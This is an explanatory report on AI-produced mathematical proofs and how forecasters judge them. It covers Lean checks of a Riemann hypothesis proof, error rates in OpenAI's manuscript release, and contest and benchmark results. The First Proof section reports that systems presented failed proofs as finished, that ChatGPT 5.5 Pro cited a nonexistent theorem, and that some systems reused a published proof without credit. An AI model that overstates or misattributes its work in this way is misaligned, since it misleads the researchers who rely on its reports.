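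We have to rely heavily on this argument when the definitions are long. In November 2026 a startup called Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. Mathlib still lacks definitions of most of the exceptional groups on that list, so Axiom's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The Xena post reports no sign that any human has checked them carefully. According to the post, by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That inference is reasonable, because a wrong definition of one group would probably make the list wrong. It would be much weaker for a theorem that a bad definition could make trivial.

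The Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, could be a harder case. A draft of its formal statement needs over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. If an AI system proved it, people would have to read those lines to know what it had proved.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is much easier to state. Mathlib's version takes two lines and uses a definition of the zeta function that experts had examined long before the proof existed. Even so, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the first formal statement announced by the number theorist David Loeffler did not exclude the point s = 1. The zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Lean's version has a meaningless one. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the problem. If the meaningless value had been zero, the formal statement would have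 been false even if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The value is about −0.977, so the omission was harmless, but the current version excludes the point anyway. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project behind these definitions.

Alpöge's release of 20 November consisted of 175,187 Lean files. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, posted these results from MIT the same day:

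| Check | What it would catch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | Broken or missing steps | No errors |
| Compare the copy of Mathlib with the official one | A doctored definition of the zeta function | Identical, byte for byte |
| List the axioms | Hidden assumptions and unfinished steps | Only the three standard axioms |
| Replay the files through Lean's kernel | Theorems that had skipped the kernel | All 175,187 accepted |
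| Run nanoda, a checker written in Rust | A bug in Lean's own kernel | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| Run con-leche | A bug in other checkers, or a flaw in Lean's logic | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| Match the theorems against separate statements that import only Mathlib | A different theorem under the same name | All five matched |

Two checkers had trouble processing the proof, but neither found an error. The first, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland had raised the limit. The second, an older version of con-leche, could not process the proof because it did not support one kind of definition in it.

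Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on servers at the University of Waterloo and got the same results on 21 November. Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude also helped to write the proof, but the verdicts come from the checkers, not from Claude. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the runs.

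Later on 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressing "full confidence" in the proof and reporting that dozens of people had compiled it. The final checks used an exported copy containing only data, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

The joint certificate covers the classical hypothesis, which concerns only the Riemann zeta function. Alpöge's files also prove a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, related functions that describe primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. The generalised theorems passed the same machine checks, but their formal statements came from Alpöge's release and had not been through Mathlib's review, so fewer people have vetted their wording. Artificial Wasteland later examined the statements clause by clause and used Lean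 to prove what each clause excludes. For example, two of them must exclude the left edge of the strip, where some of these functions have zeros.

Nobody has yet written a complete account of the proof in a form that a mathematician could read. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, describes how volunteers tried to map the proof. Only one of the files contained comments. The final argument takes up 6.6% of the proof, and the rest builds the tools for it, including established theories missing from Lean's library. Deleting unused code shortened the proof by about 8% at most, and the shortened version never compiled.

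Alpöge had a prose version, but according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI*, it ran to over 250,000 AI-written pages and Alpöge considered it unreadable "slop". Alpöge is also still working through the mathematics, so no human knew the whole argument well enough to write the paper immediately.

The proof got much shorter within a week. On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a version rewritten with several colleagues and Claude. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, and Rubinstein reports that all six kernels in the test accepted it. A longer edition of about 300,000 lines includes documentation for human readers. Jay scales down the 250,000-page version in proportion to the code and estimates that a readable proof would take fewer than 1,300 pages. That estimate is probably too low, because compact code packs more into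 each line.

Reading guides cover parts of the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and links them to the Lean source. Rubinstein's 265-page draft explanation, written with three AI systems, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 assumptions. It does not prove any of them outright, so a reader still has to rely on Lean for the hardest part.

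MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that readers using several AI models found problems within hours in Masullo's rival draft, which was written without AI. Readers can find errors in a prose proof quickly, but they take far longer to accept one as correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute will award its prize for the Riemann hypothesis only after a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years after that publication, and general acceptance among mathematicians. A forecasting question that depended on the prize could not resolve yes before late 2028.

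### The October release as a sample

Many volunteers checked the Riemann proof, so OpenAI's October release better shows what happens to AI proofs in bulk. On 10 October, four days after the release, Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results had complete Lean certificates, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 had needed repairs. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

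Xena reports that the number of withdrawals was still three by 12 November, and that around 45% of papers had some Lean code, which is a looser standard than a complete certificate. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even include a statement of the paper's main theorem. In one paper, for example, the claimed main result is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the Lean file proves only a corollary from section 5. OpenAI had never claimed that every file covered the main result, and Xena suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were ready.

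Subtracting the 38 leaves 252 theorems. If each belongs to a different manuscript, Lean code states the main theorem of about 35% of the 722 manuscripts. This fits the figure of "about a third" in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* and is probably the fairest estimate of how much of the release has formal support. Nobody had systematically run all the tests on even those manuscripts by mid-November, though Xena saw no reason to expect failures. The result on the zeta function is better supported than most, because its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition, and an outsider has repeated the check.

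Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4% of the 722, and adding the 14 manuscripts that were repaired brings the share with a known error to about 2.4%. The true share is surely higher, since these are only the errors that people found in the first few days.

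The main reason to trust the certificates is how Lean works, and the withdrawals add almost no further evidence. None of the withdrawn papers had Lean code, but more than half of all the papers had none either, so a single error had a better than even chance of falling in one of those even if the certificates made no difference.

Finding the remaining errors will be slow. In reactions collected by Proofs and Prompts, Henry Wilton expected that checking and digesting the results that mattered to him would take months, and he found the write-ups very uneven in quality. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite them. theHigherGeometer (2026) passes on a forecast that people will eventually read, understand and, where necessary, fix the proofs, and will find some more bugs in Lean in the process.

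### How often are human papers wrong?

Refereed papers also contain errors, so a known error rate of 2.4% may be less bad for mathematics than it sounds. Axiom says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, an average of about two per paper, while formalising the classification of finite simple groups. All were minor and correctable. The papers had passed peer review, and some of the most careful specialists in algebra had relied on them.

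The 47 papers do not give an error rate without a count of the papers Axiom examined and found clean. There is no good systematic estimate for refereed mathematics as a whole. The two samples were also checked differently. Axiom's system had to justify every step, whereas readers of the October release mostly skimmed difficult papers for a few days. A fair comparison would require formalising random samples of refereed papers and AI papers, then counting how many main theorems survive in each.

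Referees also struggle with long arguments. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the corrected argument grew to more than 500 pages. There was no complete formal check until November 2026.

Formal checking has become much faster. In September Anthropic's agents needed 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, producing 13 million lines of code, and in November the company said the same job took 30 hours. The quality of formalisations has varied. A Meta project that claimed in May to have formalised 26 textbooks was "riddled with errors", according to Quanta Magazine, although experts were satisfied with the later work by Anthropic and Axiom. At the current pace, formalising the rest of the October papers could take less time than refereeing them, and it would give the first decent measurement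 of how often the model's prose proofs are wrong.

### Old proofs and missing credit

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks these problems, objected that "open" on the site only meant that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found the solutions in old papers. Weil deleted the post.

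The claim failed only because the proofs were not new; their correctness was not in dispute. A Lean certificate could not have supported the claim of novelty, because Lean checks only whether a proof is correct. A forecast that AI would solve ten open problems by the end of that month would have looked right for about a day and then wrong. GPT-5's search was still useful, since a specialist can take weeks to find a forgotten paper that uses different terminology.

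This kind of mistake is most likely for minor problems. Mathematicians would have noticed an earlier proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but hundreds of the questions that AI systems now attempt have had only a handful of readers. Some of the obscure problems now counted as solved will therefore probably be removed from the count later.

A result can be correct and new but still use somebody else's ideas without crediting them. In August 2026, Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported complaints from mathematicians about how OpenAI had presented its ten results.

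The Navier–Stokes proof led to a more specific complaint in September. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* that Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had developed related work partly with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and said this work might have influenced the model's proof without attribution. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did without knowing what data reached the model. If it did, the theorem would be just as true, but it would be weaker evidence that the model can find such a proof by itself.

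Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter. They criticised AI companies for putting competitive speed ahead of verification, attribution and the sharing of mathematical understanding.

Complaints continued after the October manuscripts. Nellore and colleagues found that citations could be incomplete, and Wilton objected that OpenAI had not named any authors. OpenAI published procedures for correcting papers and citations, and promised to improve the citations in future releases. Better citations would also make it much easier for forecasters to see which steps the model contributed.

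### Can people trust a proof that nobody understands?

Mathematicians disagree about how far to trust an AI-made proof partly because they want different things from proofs. Hales values the reliability of mathematics above all, because science and civilisation depend on it, and knows that human checking is fallible. Referees could not fully certify Hales's original proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, so Hales led a project to formalise it, which took about 20 person-years. On this view, a proof that has passed several independent checkers deserves more trust than one that two referees found convincing, whether or not people can read it easily.

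Mathematicians already rely on arguments that no individual understands, so it is hard to reject the Riemann proof on that ground alone. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups covers tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta Magazine, nobody had ever fully understood it, yet people cited it for decades. If trust required understanding, mathematicians would have to reject much of that work too.

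Those on the other side mostly accept that the checked theorems are true. Nicholas Williams wrote to Proofs and Prompts that the end goal "must always be human understanding". Mathematicians also use proofs to learn methods, find better questions and train the next generation, and they can do none of this with a file that only a computer can follow. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI, but they worry about such files piling up. They think a rushed attempt to formalise everything would waste resources at best and would more likely do lasting damage.

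Understanding a proof also helps people judge whether its formal statement is the intended one. Someone who can explain why a theorem holds is likely to notice when its formal version is too easy. For example, anyone who knows Euclid's argument would notice if a proof about primes used only the number zero. This matters more when the statement and its definitions are long. The Riemann hypothesis takes two lines on top of definitions that many experts have checked, so understanding the proof would add very little to anyone's confidence that it is true. With the Hodge conjecture, a mistake could be anywhere in 10,000 lines of definitions. A proof of it that nobody understood would deserve less trust than the Riemann proof, even if every checker accepted both.

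## What did competitions and formal proof benchmarks tell forecasters?

Until 2026, forecasters had little mathematical research by AI to extrapolate from, so they relied heavily on tests with known answers. The most famous is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students, where AI systems went from a silver-medal score in 2024 to full marks in 2026. Over roughly the same two years, the best score on PutnamBench, a set of university contest problems with proofs checked by the software Lean, rose from almost zero to 100%. These scores showed that AI was getting better at proofs very quickly, but not when it would start to settle open problems.

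### How the olympiad works

The IMO's *Regulations* (2025) call for new problems in pre-university mathematics, and every participating country except the host can propose up to six. A committee in the host country draws up a shortlist, and the national team leaders choose the final six. Contestants get three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day and no books, calculators or computers.

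Each problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42, and contestants have to write out full proofs. A correct final answer without a proof earns one point at most, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. The olympiad coach Evan Chen (2025), who was one of the markers, describes the marking in *IMO 2024 and 2025*. Before the exam, the organisers agree on how many points each kind of partial progress is worth. A team's leaders and the host's markers assess each script separately, then meet to settle the score. The markers have a big advantage over the referee of a research paper, because they already know how to solve the problem. Their guide for one 2024 problem contained seven solutions.

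At the International Mathematical Olympiad, normally no more than half of the contestants win medals, and the organisers award gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3. About one contestant in twelve therefore gets gold, and the score needed depends on how well the contestants do that year. This makes it hard to forecast whether an AI system will win gold, because the required score falls when the problems are unusually hard for people, even if they suit AI systems.

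### From silver to full marks

In July 2024 Google's systems solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal, though they took two to three days. AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, solved three, and a specialised geometry system solved the fourth. AlphaProof's three included the last problem, which almost no contestant solved. People solve it by proving general properties of an unknown function. AlphaProof instead applied the given condition over and over, producing what Epoch AI describes as a long, tedious case-by-case analysis. It failed on both problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, where this approach didn't seem to work.

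The systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that scored 35 points in July 2025 were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. Avigad counts four companies that claimed gold that summer, two with prose proofs and two with formal ones. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new contests, found that the public models it tried on the same problems scored below 40%.

The jump from silver to gold was also less impressive than it looked, because the gold-level systems of 2025 solved nothing as hard as the hardest problem AlphaProof solved when it reached silver level in 2024. Evan Chen rates the difficulty of olympiad problems from 5 (easy) to 50 (extremely hard). Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the gold-level systems solved five problems rated between 5 and 25, and all failed to solve the sixth, which was rated 50. The hardest problem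 AlphaProof solved the year before was rated 40.

The models had, however, become much more reliable. Each had one chance to submit, and the five long prose proofs contained no logical gaps. This probably mattered more than the medal to forecasters of trustworthy mathematics, because language models had been notably bad at writing rigorous proofs only a few months earlier.

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. After the students had finished, the companies received the problems and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human help and that the organisers marked its solutions. The test was better controlled than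 the one in 2025. That year the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisation could not validate the AI companies' methods, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*.

*RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026) reports that the Xiaohongshu model with the perfect score was the lightest of a family of three. The investor Deedy Das also reported 42 out of 42 for four other systems. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) describes a gold-level result from a cheap model. When this many systems can get top marks, forecasters can no longer use the contest to tell which is best or how fast the best one is improving.

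Programming contests had similar results. At the 2025 ICPC, the top contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder.

### Problems that Lean can mark

The olympiad has six new problems a year, and experts must mark the answers. A formal benchmark has hundreds of problems, each written as a Lean statement with the proof missing, and Lean checks the answers in minutes. A proof that Lean's kernel rejects gets no partial credit.

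An early benchmark of this kind, miniF2F, has 488 problems from school textbooks and contests, including some from the olympiad. Standard automatic solvers can do many of them immediately, which limits what a high score means. In 2024 Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues introduced the harder PutnamBench, which draws on the William Lowell Putnam Competition. The median score in this contest for North American undergraduates is typically zero out of 120. PutnamBench now has 672 problems in Lean.

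One of the easier Putnam questions, from 1988, takes two whole numbers a and b, both at least 2. It asks for a proof that their product can always be written as xy + xz + yz + 1, where x, y and z are positive whole numbers. In Lean, the problem looks roughly like this:

```
import Mathlib

theorem putnam_example (a b : ℤ) (ha : 2 ≤ a) (hb : 2 ≤ b) :
    ∃ x y z : ℤ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
      a * b = x * y + x * z + y * z + 1 := by
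  sorry
```

The symbol `∃` means "there exist". The trick is to set z = 1, because the right-hand side then becomes (x + 1)(y + 1), and the choices x = a − 1 and y = b − 1 finish the job. An AI system would replace `sorry` with this line:

```
  exact ⟨a - 1, b - 1, 1, by omega, by omega, by omega, by ring⟩
```

The three uses of `omega` check that the chosen numbers are positive, and `ring` checks the algebra. Most of the problems need far more work. Proofs by Aleph, a proving system from the company Logical Intelligence, averaged 924 lines, and the longest was 7,598.

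### How quickly PutnamBench filled up

When PutnamBench came out, it contained 640 Lean problems, and Tsoukalas (2024) reported that the methods tested had solved one of them. The later scores in this table come from Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*, which tracks published results, and from Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) and the company's earlier reports.

| Date | System | Problems solved | Share |
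|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | All methods tested | 1 of 640 | 0.2% |
| September 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 | 70% |
| 30 November 2025 | Aleph | 500 of 660 | 76% |
| 19 December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 of 660 | 88% |
| 22 December 2025 | Aleph | 637 of 672 | 95% |
| 6 January 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 | 99.4% |
| 25 August 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 | 100% |

Much of the improvement seems to have come from better general-purpose models. Hilbert solved 462 problems with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a version with a smaller open model, gpt-oss-120b, solved only 88. If that comparison is fair, a forecaster in 2025 would have learned more from following general language models than specialised provers.

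Higher spending also contributed to the gains. Aleph's average cost per solved problem was about $23 in November, $54 in late December and $68 in January. Assuming each average covers every problem solved up to that date, the 137 problems that Aleph added in December cost about $170 each, and the 31 added by 6 January cost about $360 each. The most expensive problem in the final run cost $1,468.74. A chart of scores alone would therefore have made the last problems look easier to solve than they were.

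The models might have seen the answers to these problems in training. The PutnamBench team published no formal proofs, to keep them out of training data, but the problems date from 1962 to 2023 and people have written up solutions to many of them. The 2025 Putnam was a cleaner test because its problems were new. By the time it ended on 6 December, the startup Axiom Math's prover had solved eight of the 12 problems in Lean. It solved the other four over the following days, according to the company's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. Memorised solutions can't explain that result, so most of the rise in PutnamBench scores was probably real.

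A benchmark is saturated when the best systems solve so much of it that better systems can't score visibly higher. For PutnamBench, the errors in its own statements suggest a threshold. While working through the problems, Aleph found that 28 formal statements, about 4% of the total, did not match the English originals, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28 corrections. Once scores passed about 95%, the share of problems left unsolved was no bigger than the share with known errors. PutnamBench therefore stopped being informative about the best systems between 22 December 2025 and 6 January 2026.

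Between January and late August, the top score on PutnamBench rose by only four problems. In those months, AI systems disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, and OpenAI published its ten August results. Forecasters could see almost none of this progress in PutnamBench scores.

The Lean community has since started a harder benchmark called lean-eval. The community describes the problems as hard but usually not open, and prefers ones that already have a published solution in prose. In September 2026 Axiom's prover led the leaderboard with 264 problems solved. Systems have more room to improve on lean-eval than on PutnamBench, but it mainly measures how well they can turn known mathematics into Lean. A high score would be weak evidence that a system can find a proof nobody has written.

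### Why contest scores might not carry over to research

Many mathematicians warned against reading too much into the olympiad gold medals of 2025. Olympiad contestants know that a solution exists, and they are usually told which statement to prove. Researchers on the unit-distance problem had no such help. Erdős's conjecture was false, so anyone who spent years trying to prove it was working in the wrong direction.

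Solutions to contest problems are also short. Contestants have an average of an hour and a half for each problem. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, pointed out that good research takes months or years. In a comment that Willison (2025) reproduces, he listed long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data as possible obstacles to autonomous research. He also said that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not clearly on the horizon.

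Terence Tao raised a related problem in interviews that Epoch AI published before AI systems reached gold. A researcher whose first approach fails has to learn from the failure, and Tao thought the AI systems of the time were terrible at this. Mathematicians publish their best proofs and not their failed attempts, so models had few failed attempts to learn from.

Finally, much of a mathematician's skill lies in finding questions that are both worth answering and possible to answer, and contests don't test this because the organizers choose the problems. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus argued that the skills the olympiad tests are far from the most important ones in original research. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would arrive within a year, which Marcus called "pure fantasy".

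### Why they might

OpenAI argued that research needs the same skills as contests, applied for longer. Its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, lists four tests by the time a top human needs for one problem: about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K (school word problems), 1 minute and 10 minutes for the next two, and 100 minutes for the olympiad. Each time is ten times longer than the last. If this trend continued, research was not very far away. A month of full-time work is about 10,000 minutes, two more steps beyond the olympiad, and nine years is about a million minutes, or four steps.

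This argument measures difficulty by how long people take, which can put problems in the wrong order for a machine. In MathArena's test, no public model solved the 2025 olympiad problem that humans found easiest. The problem involved lines crossing a triangle of points, and one simple observation about the triangle's sides solves it. Even the gold-level models needed paragraphs of algebra to prove what a person can see in a picture.

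Contests also barely test one of the biggest advantages of language models, which is that they have read a large part of the mathematical literature. Organisers restrict problems to school mathematics so that no student gains much from extra reading, but in research that reading is a great help. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) describes how OpenAI's model disproved the unit-distance conjecture with ideas from algebraic number theory. Few people who work on that kind of geometry would have been ready to use those ideas.

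Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician at Brown University and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, concluded from the gold medals that mathematicians were less than a year away from using AI to solve open research problems, according to Daily Sabah. His forecast was correct. Ernest Ryu settled Nesterov's question with ChatGPT's help three months later, and the unit-distance disproof came in the tenth month.

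The sceptics were right that contests and research differ, but most of the differences they named delayed AI less than they expected. AI systems have now found proofs without any guarantee that one existed, and some of those proofs are hundreds of pages long. OpenAI estimates that its average October result took less time than one day's exam at the olympiad. Machine hours and human hours are not equivalent, but this suggests that "months or years" was a poor guide to how long an AI system would need. Schmidt's prediction is hard to grade because nobody defined "world-class", but it no longer looked far-fetched after the disproofs of May and July 2026.

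The objection about choosing problems has held up better, though it mattered less for this forecast than it seemed to. With famous open problems, as with contest problems, someone has already chosen the problem and stated it precisely. OpenAI could give its model thousands of such problems and keep whatever results it produced. Contest scores were therefore a better guide to famous open problems than to everyday research, where finding a good question is part of the job.

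### How long was the lag?

OpenAI announced its gold-level score on 19 July 2025. The unit-distance disproof followed about 10 months later, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis 16 months later. It is tempting to turn this into a rule, for example that AI reaches research level in a field about a year after it masters the field's contests. But the interval depends heavily on which events mark its start and end:

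| Starting point | Months to Ryu's result (October 2025) | Months to the unit-distance disproof (May 2026) | Months to the Riemann proof (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad silver level, July 2024 | 15 | 22 | 28 |
| Olympiad gold level, July 2025 | 3 | 10 | 16 |
| 99.4% on PutnamBench, January 2026 | −3 | 4 | 10 |
| Olympiad full marks, July 2026 | −9 | −2 | 4 |

A negative number means that the research result came first. An AI system disproved a well-known conjecture two months before any AI system got full marks in an officially marked school contest. This is partly because the olympiad is held once a year, so a system that becomes good enough in August has to wait until the following July. The date for gold-level performance has the same problem. By May 2025, Google had announced that a Gemini model had solved a US olympiad problem with a difficulty rating of 30, harder than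 anything the gold-level models solved in July.

Even if everyone agreed on the start and end, we could learn very little about the typical lag from one example. Suppose lags of this kind vary from field to field according to an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, with an unknown mean. After a single observed lag of 10 months, a 90% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 3 months to about 16 years. The range is narrower if lags are more regular than this model assumes, but we can't tell how regular they are from one observation.

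The lag also depends on how fast companies improve their models and how much they spend on hard problems, so there is no good reason to think it is a fixed property of mathematics. The model that settled Navier–Stokes, for instance, did so less than four weeks after its training began. If companies had invested more slowly, the proofs could have come several years after the gold medals.

The medals may have shortened the lag. Quanta Magazine reports that the olympiad results led mathematicians who had dismissed AI models as too error-prone to start experimenting with them, and Ryu was among those who began to pay more attention. So the 10 months partly measure how quickly people reacted to the news. In a field without a famous contest, researchers might take longer to notice that the models have become useful.

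## What do tests on unpublished and unsolved problems show?

A model can sometimes answer an old contest problem because it has read the solution, so newer tests use questions whose answers are either unknown or kept private by a few mathematicians. By October 2026, the best AI system could prove nine out of ten unpublished statements from current research. On open problems that a specialist picked for their difficulty and interest, the best score in September was 3%.

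Organisers who already have an unpublished answer know that the problem is solvable and roughly how hard it was for a person. However, they need new problems for every round, because publishing the results gives the answers away. Open problems can be reused until somebody solves them, but some may have no solution, so a low score could mean either that the AI systems are weak or that the problems are impossible.

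### FrontierMath's final answers

The research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 as a mostly private collection of new problems with known solutions. According to systems-analysis.ru, the problems range from advanced undergraduate and olympiad-style questions to contemporary research mathematics. Epoch AI sorts them into four tiers, and Tier 4 is the hardest. Most have a definite final answer that a program can compare with the correct one.

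This makes grading inexpensive and consistent, but the program doesn't check the argument. A program that checked only the answer would have accepted ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's response to a problem from *First Proof*, a project that requires full proofs. The problem was to determine whether a certain random process can have more than one stable long-run distribution. The model correctly answered that it can't, but its proof misquoted a published theorem at the crucial step, and all three referees rejected it.

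When FrontierMath launched, the best models solved less than 2% of its problems. By the end of 2025, AI systems were solving problems "designed to be solvable only by top human experts", according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement for a later set of problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in Tier 4, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). Every problem in that tier has therefore been solved by at least one model. That is a weaker achievement than one model solving them all in a single run, but it leaves little room for the benchmark to distinguish between future models.

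According to Epoch AI's *Open Problems* page, OpenAI, whose model finished Tier 4, funded the creation of the original four tiers, but Epoch AI developed its newer set of unsolved problems independently and is the sole owner of that set.

### Unsolved problems that a program can check

Epoch AI released a pilot of the newer set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, in early 2026 with 14 problems, and the set has since grown to 50. Mathematicians propose problems from their own research that people have seriously tried and failed to solve. They rate how much a solution would matter as "moderately interesting", "solid result", "major advance" or "breakthrough".

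One problem rated as a major advance asks for a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular, very rare kind of symmetry. Many mathematicians believe one exists, but no known search method can find it. It would be a breakthrough to find an algorithm that decides whether any given knot can be undone by letting the string pass through itself exactly once.

For the pilot, contributors also guessed how long the best-suited mathematician would need for an even chance of success. The shortest guess was a few weeks, and the longest was three to ten years. Mathematicians warned Epoch AI that these numbers might be no better than noise.

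A program can check a proposed polynomial quickly. Some problems ask for a method that works for every whole number, so the program tries the method on large numbers for which nobody has an answer. Passing is strong evidence, but not proof, that the method works. The programs can also be faulty. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because the programs checking them could not reliably recognise a correct solution.

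Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution in the required form. With 50 problems, the highest possible score is therefore probably between 30 and 45, and nobody knows which problems to exclude.

When Epoch AI launched the full set in July, it ran each model four times on each problem, with web search and up to a million output tokens per run. Epoch AI says it counts a solution towards the headline score only after a mathematician has confirmed it. The first problem AI solved was in the lowest category. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes it as a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to prove it. Brian had expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal.

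By August 2026, AI had reportedly solved three of the 50 problems. That count is probably out of date, because a newer OpenAI model settled Navier–Stokes the following month. On 16 September, Epoch AI changed how it records solutions by people and AI working together, so newer counts may not be comparable with older ones.

Epoch AI's pilot was a poor guide to how models would soon perform on open problems. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could solve easier versions with known answers but made little progress on the open ones. Sometimes they identified a problem as open and stopped working on it. A few months later, an OpenAI model disproved the unit-distance conjecture. Epoch AI had tried only simple prompts in the companies' web apps and suspected that the models needed much more reasoning time, so the failures were not a good basis for a forecast.

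### Ten questions and a panel of referees

*First Proof* asks for full proofs in prose. Abouzaid and colleagues designed it to test what AI systems can do without an expert guiding them. The first batch, in February 2026, was too loosely run to measure this. The organisers posted ten questions, let anybody work on them for a week and then released the solutions. They didn't grade the entries or check how much people had helped the AI systems.

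OpenAI tried all ten with a model that was still in training. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it estimated that at least five of its proofs had a high chance of being correct. It had initially thought that a sixth proof, for problem 2, was probably correct too, but within a week it changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis.

OpenAI's staff also suggested that the model retry promising strategies, asked it to expand proofs after experts commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. The result therefore shows what the model can do with skilled human help. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians.

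For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The referees didn't know which system had written which proof, because the organisers had replaced the systems' names with those of animals such as Ocelot and Badger. Three of the four systems were harnesses, meaning software that calls a model many times and has it check its own work. These are the editorial decisions and costs that Abouzaid and colleagues published in June:

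| System | Passed | Needed major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine results because OpenAI server errors stopped it from answering problem 6. Momus also had technical faults, so its score probably understates what it could do.

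Across the four systems, 17 of the 39 submissions passed. The organisers' summaries describe only six of the 22 failures as stating a gap or showing signs that the system had detected a mistake. The systems therefore presented up to 16 failed answers as finished, alongside the 17 that passed, so an apparently complete proof in this test had only about an even chance of passing.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did not point out a gap in any of its five failed answers. The prompt probably made this worse, because OpenAI instructed the model to work very hard and "not return until a complete proof is achieved". On problem 4, the model derived the answer in a few easy steps from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, but the paper contains no such theorem. Because the steps themselves are valid, readers can't catch this kind of error by following the logic.

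Some of the successes were impressive. On a problem about random heat flow, ProofCouncil proved a stronger intermediate result than the human authors had, and all three referees rated its proof as essentially flawless. Other solutions stayed close to existing work. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had also set the problem. Two didn't cite Schwartz's paper, and the third cited it only as background. The organisers said they would have flagged a human submission like this for plagiarism.

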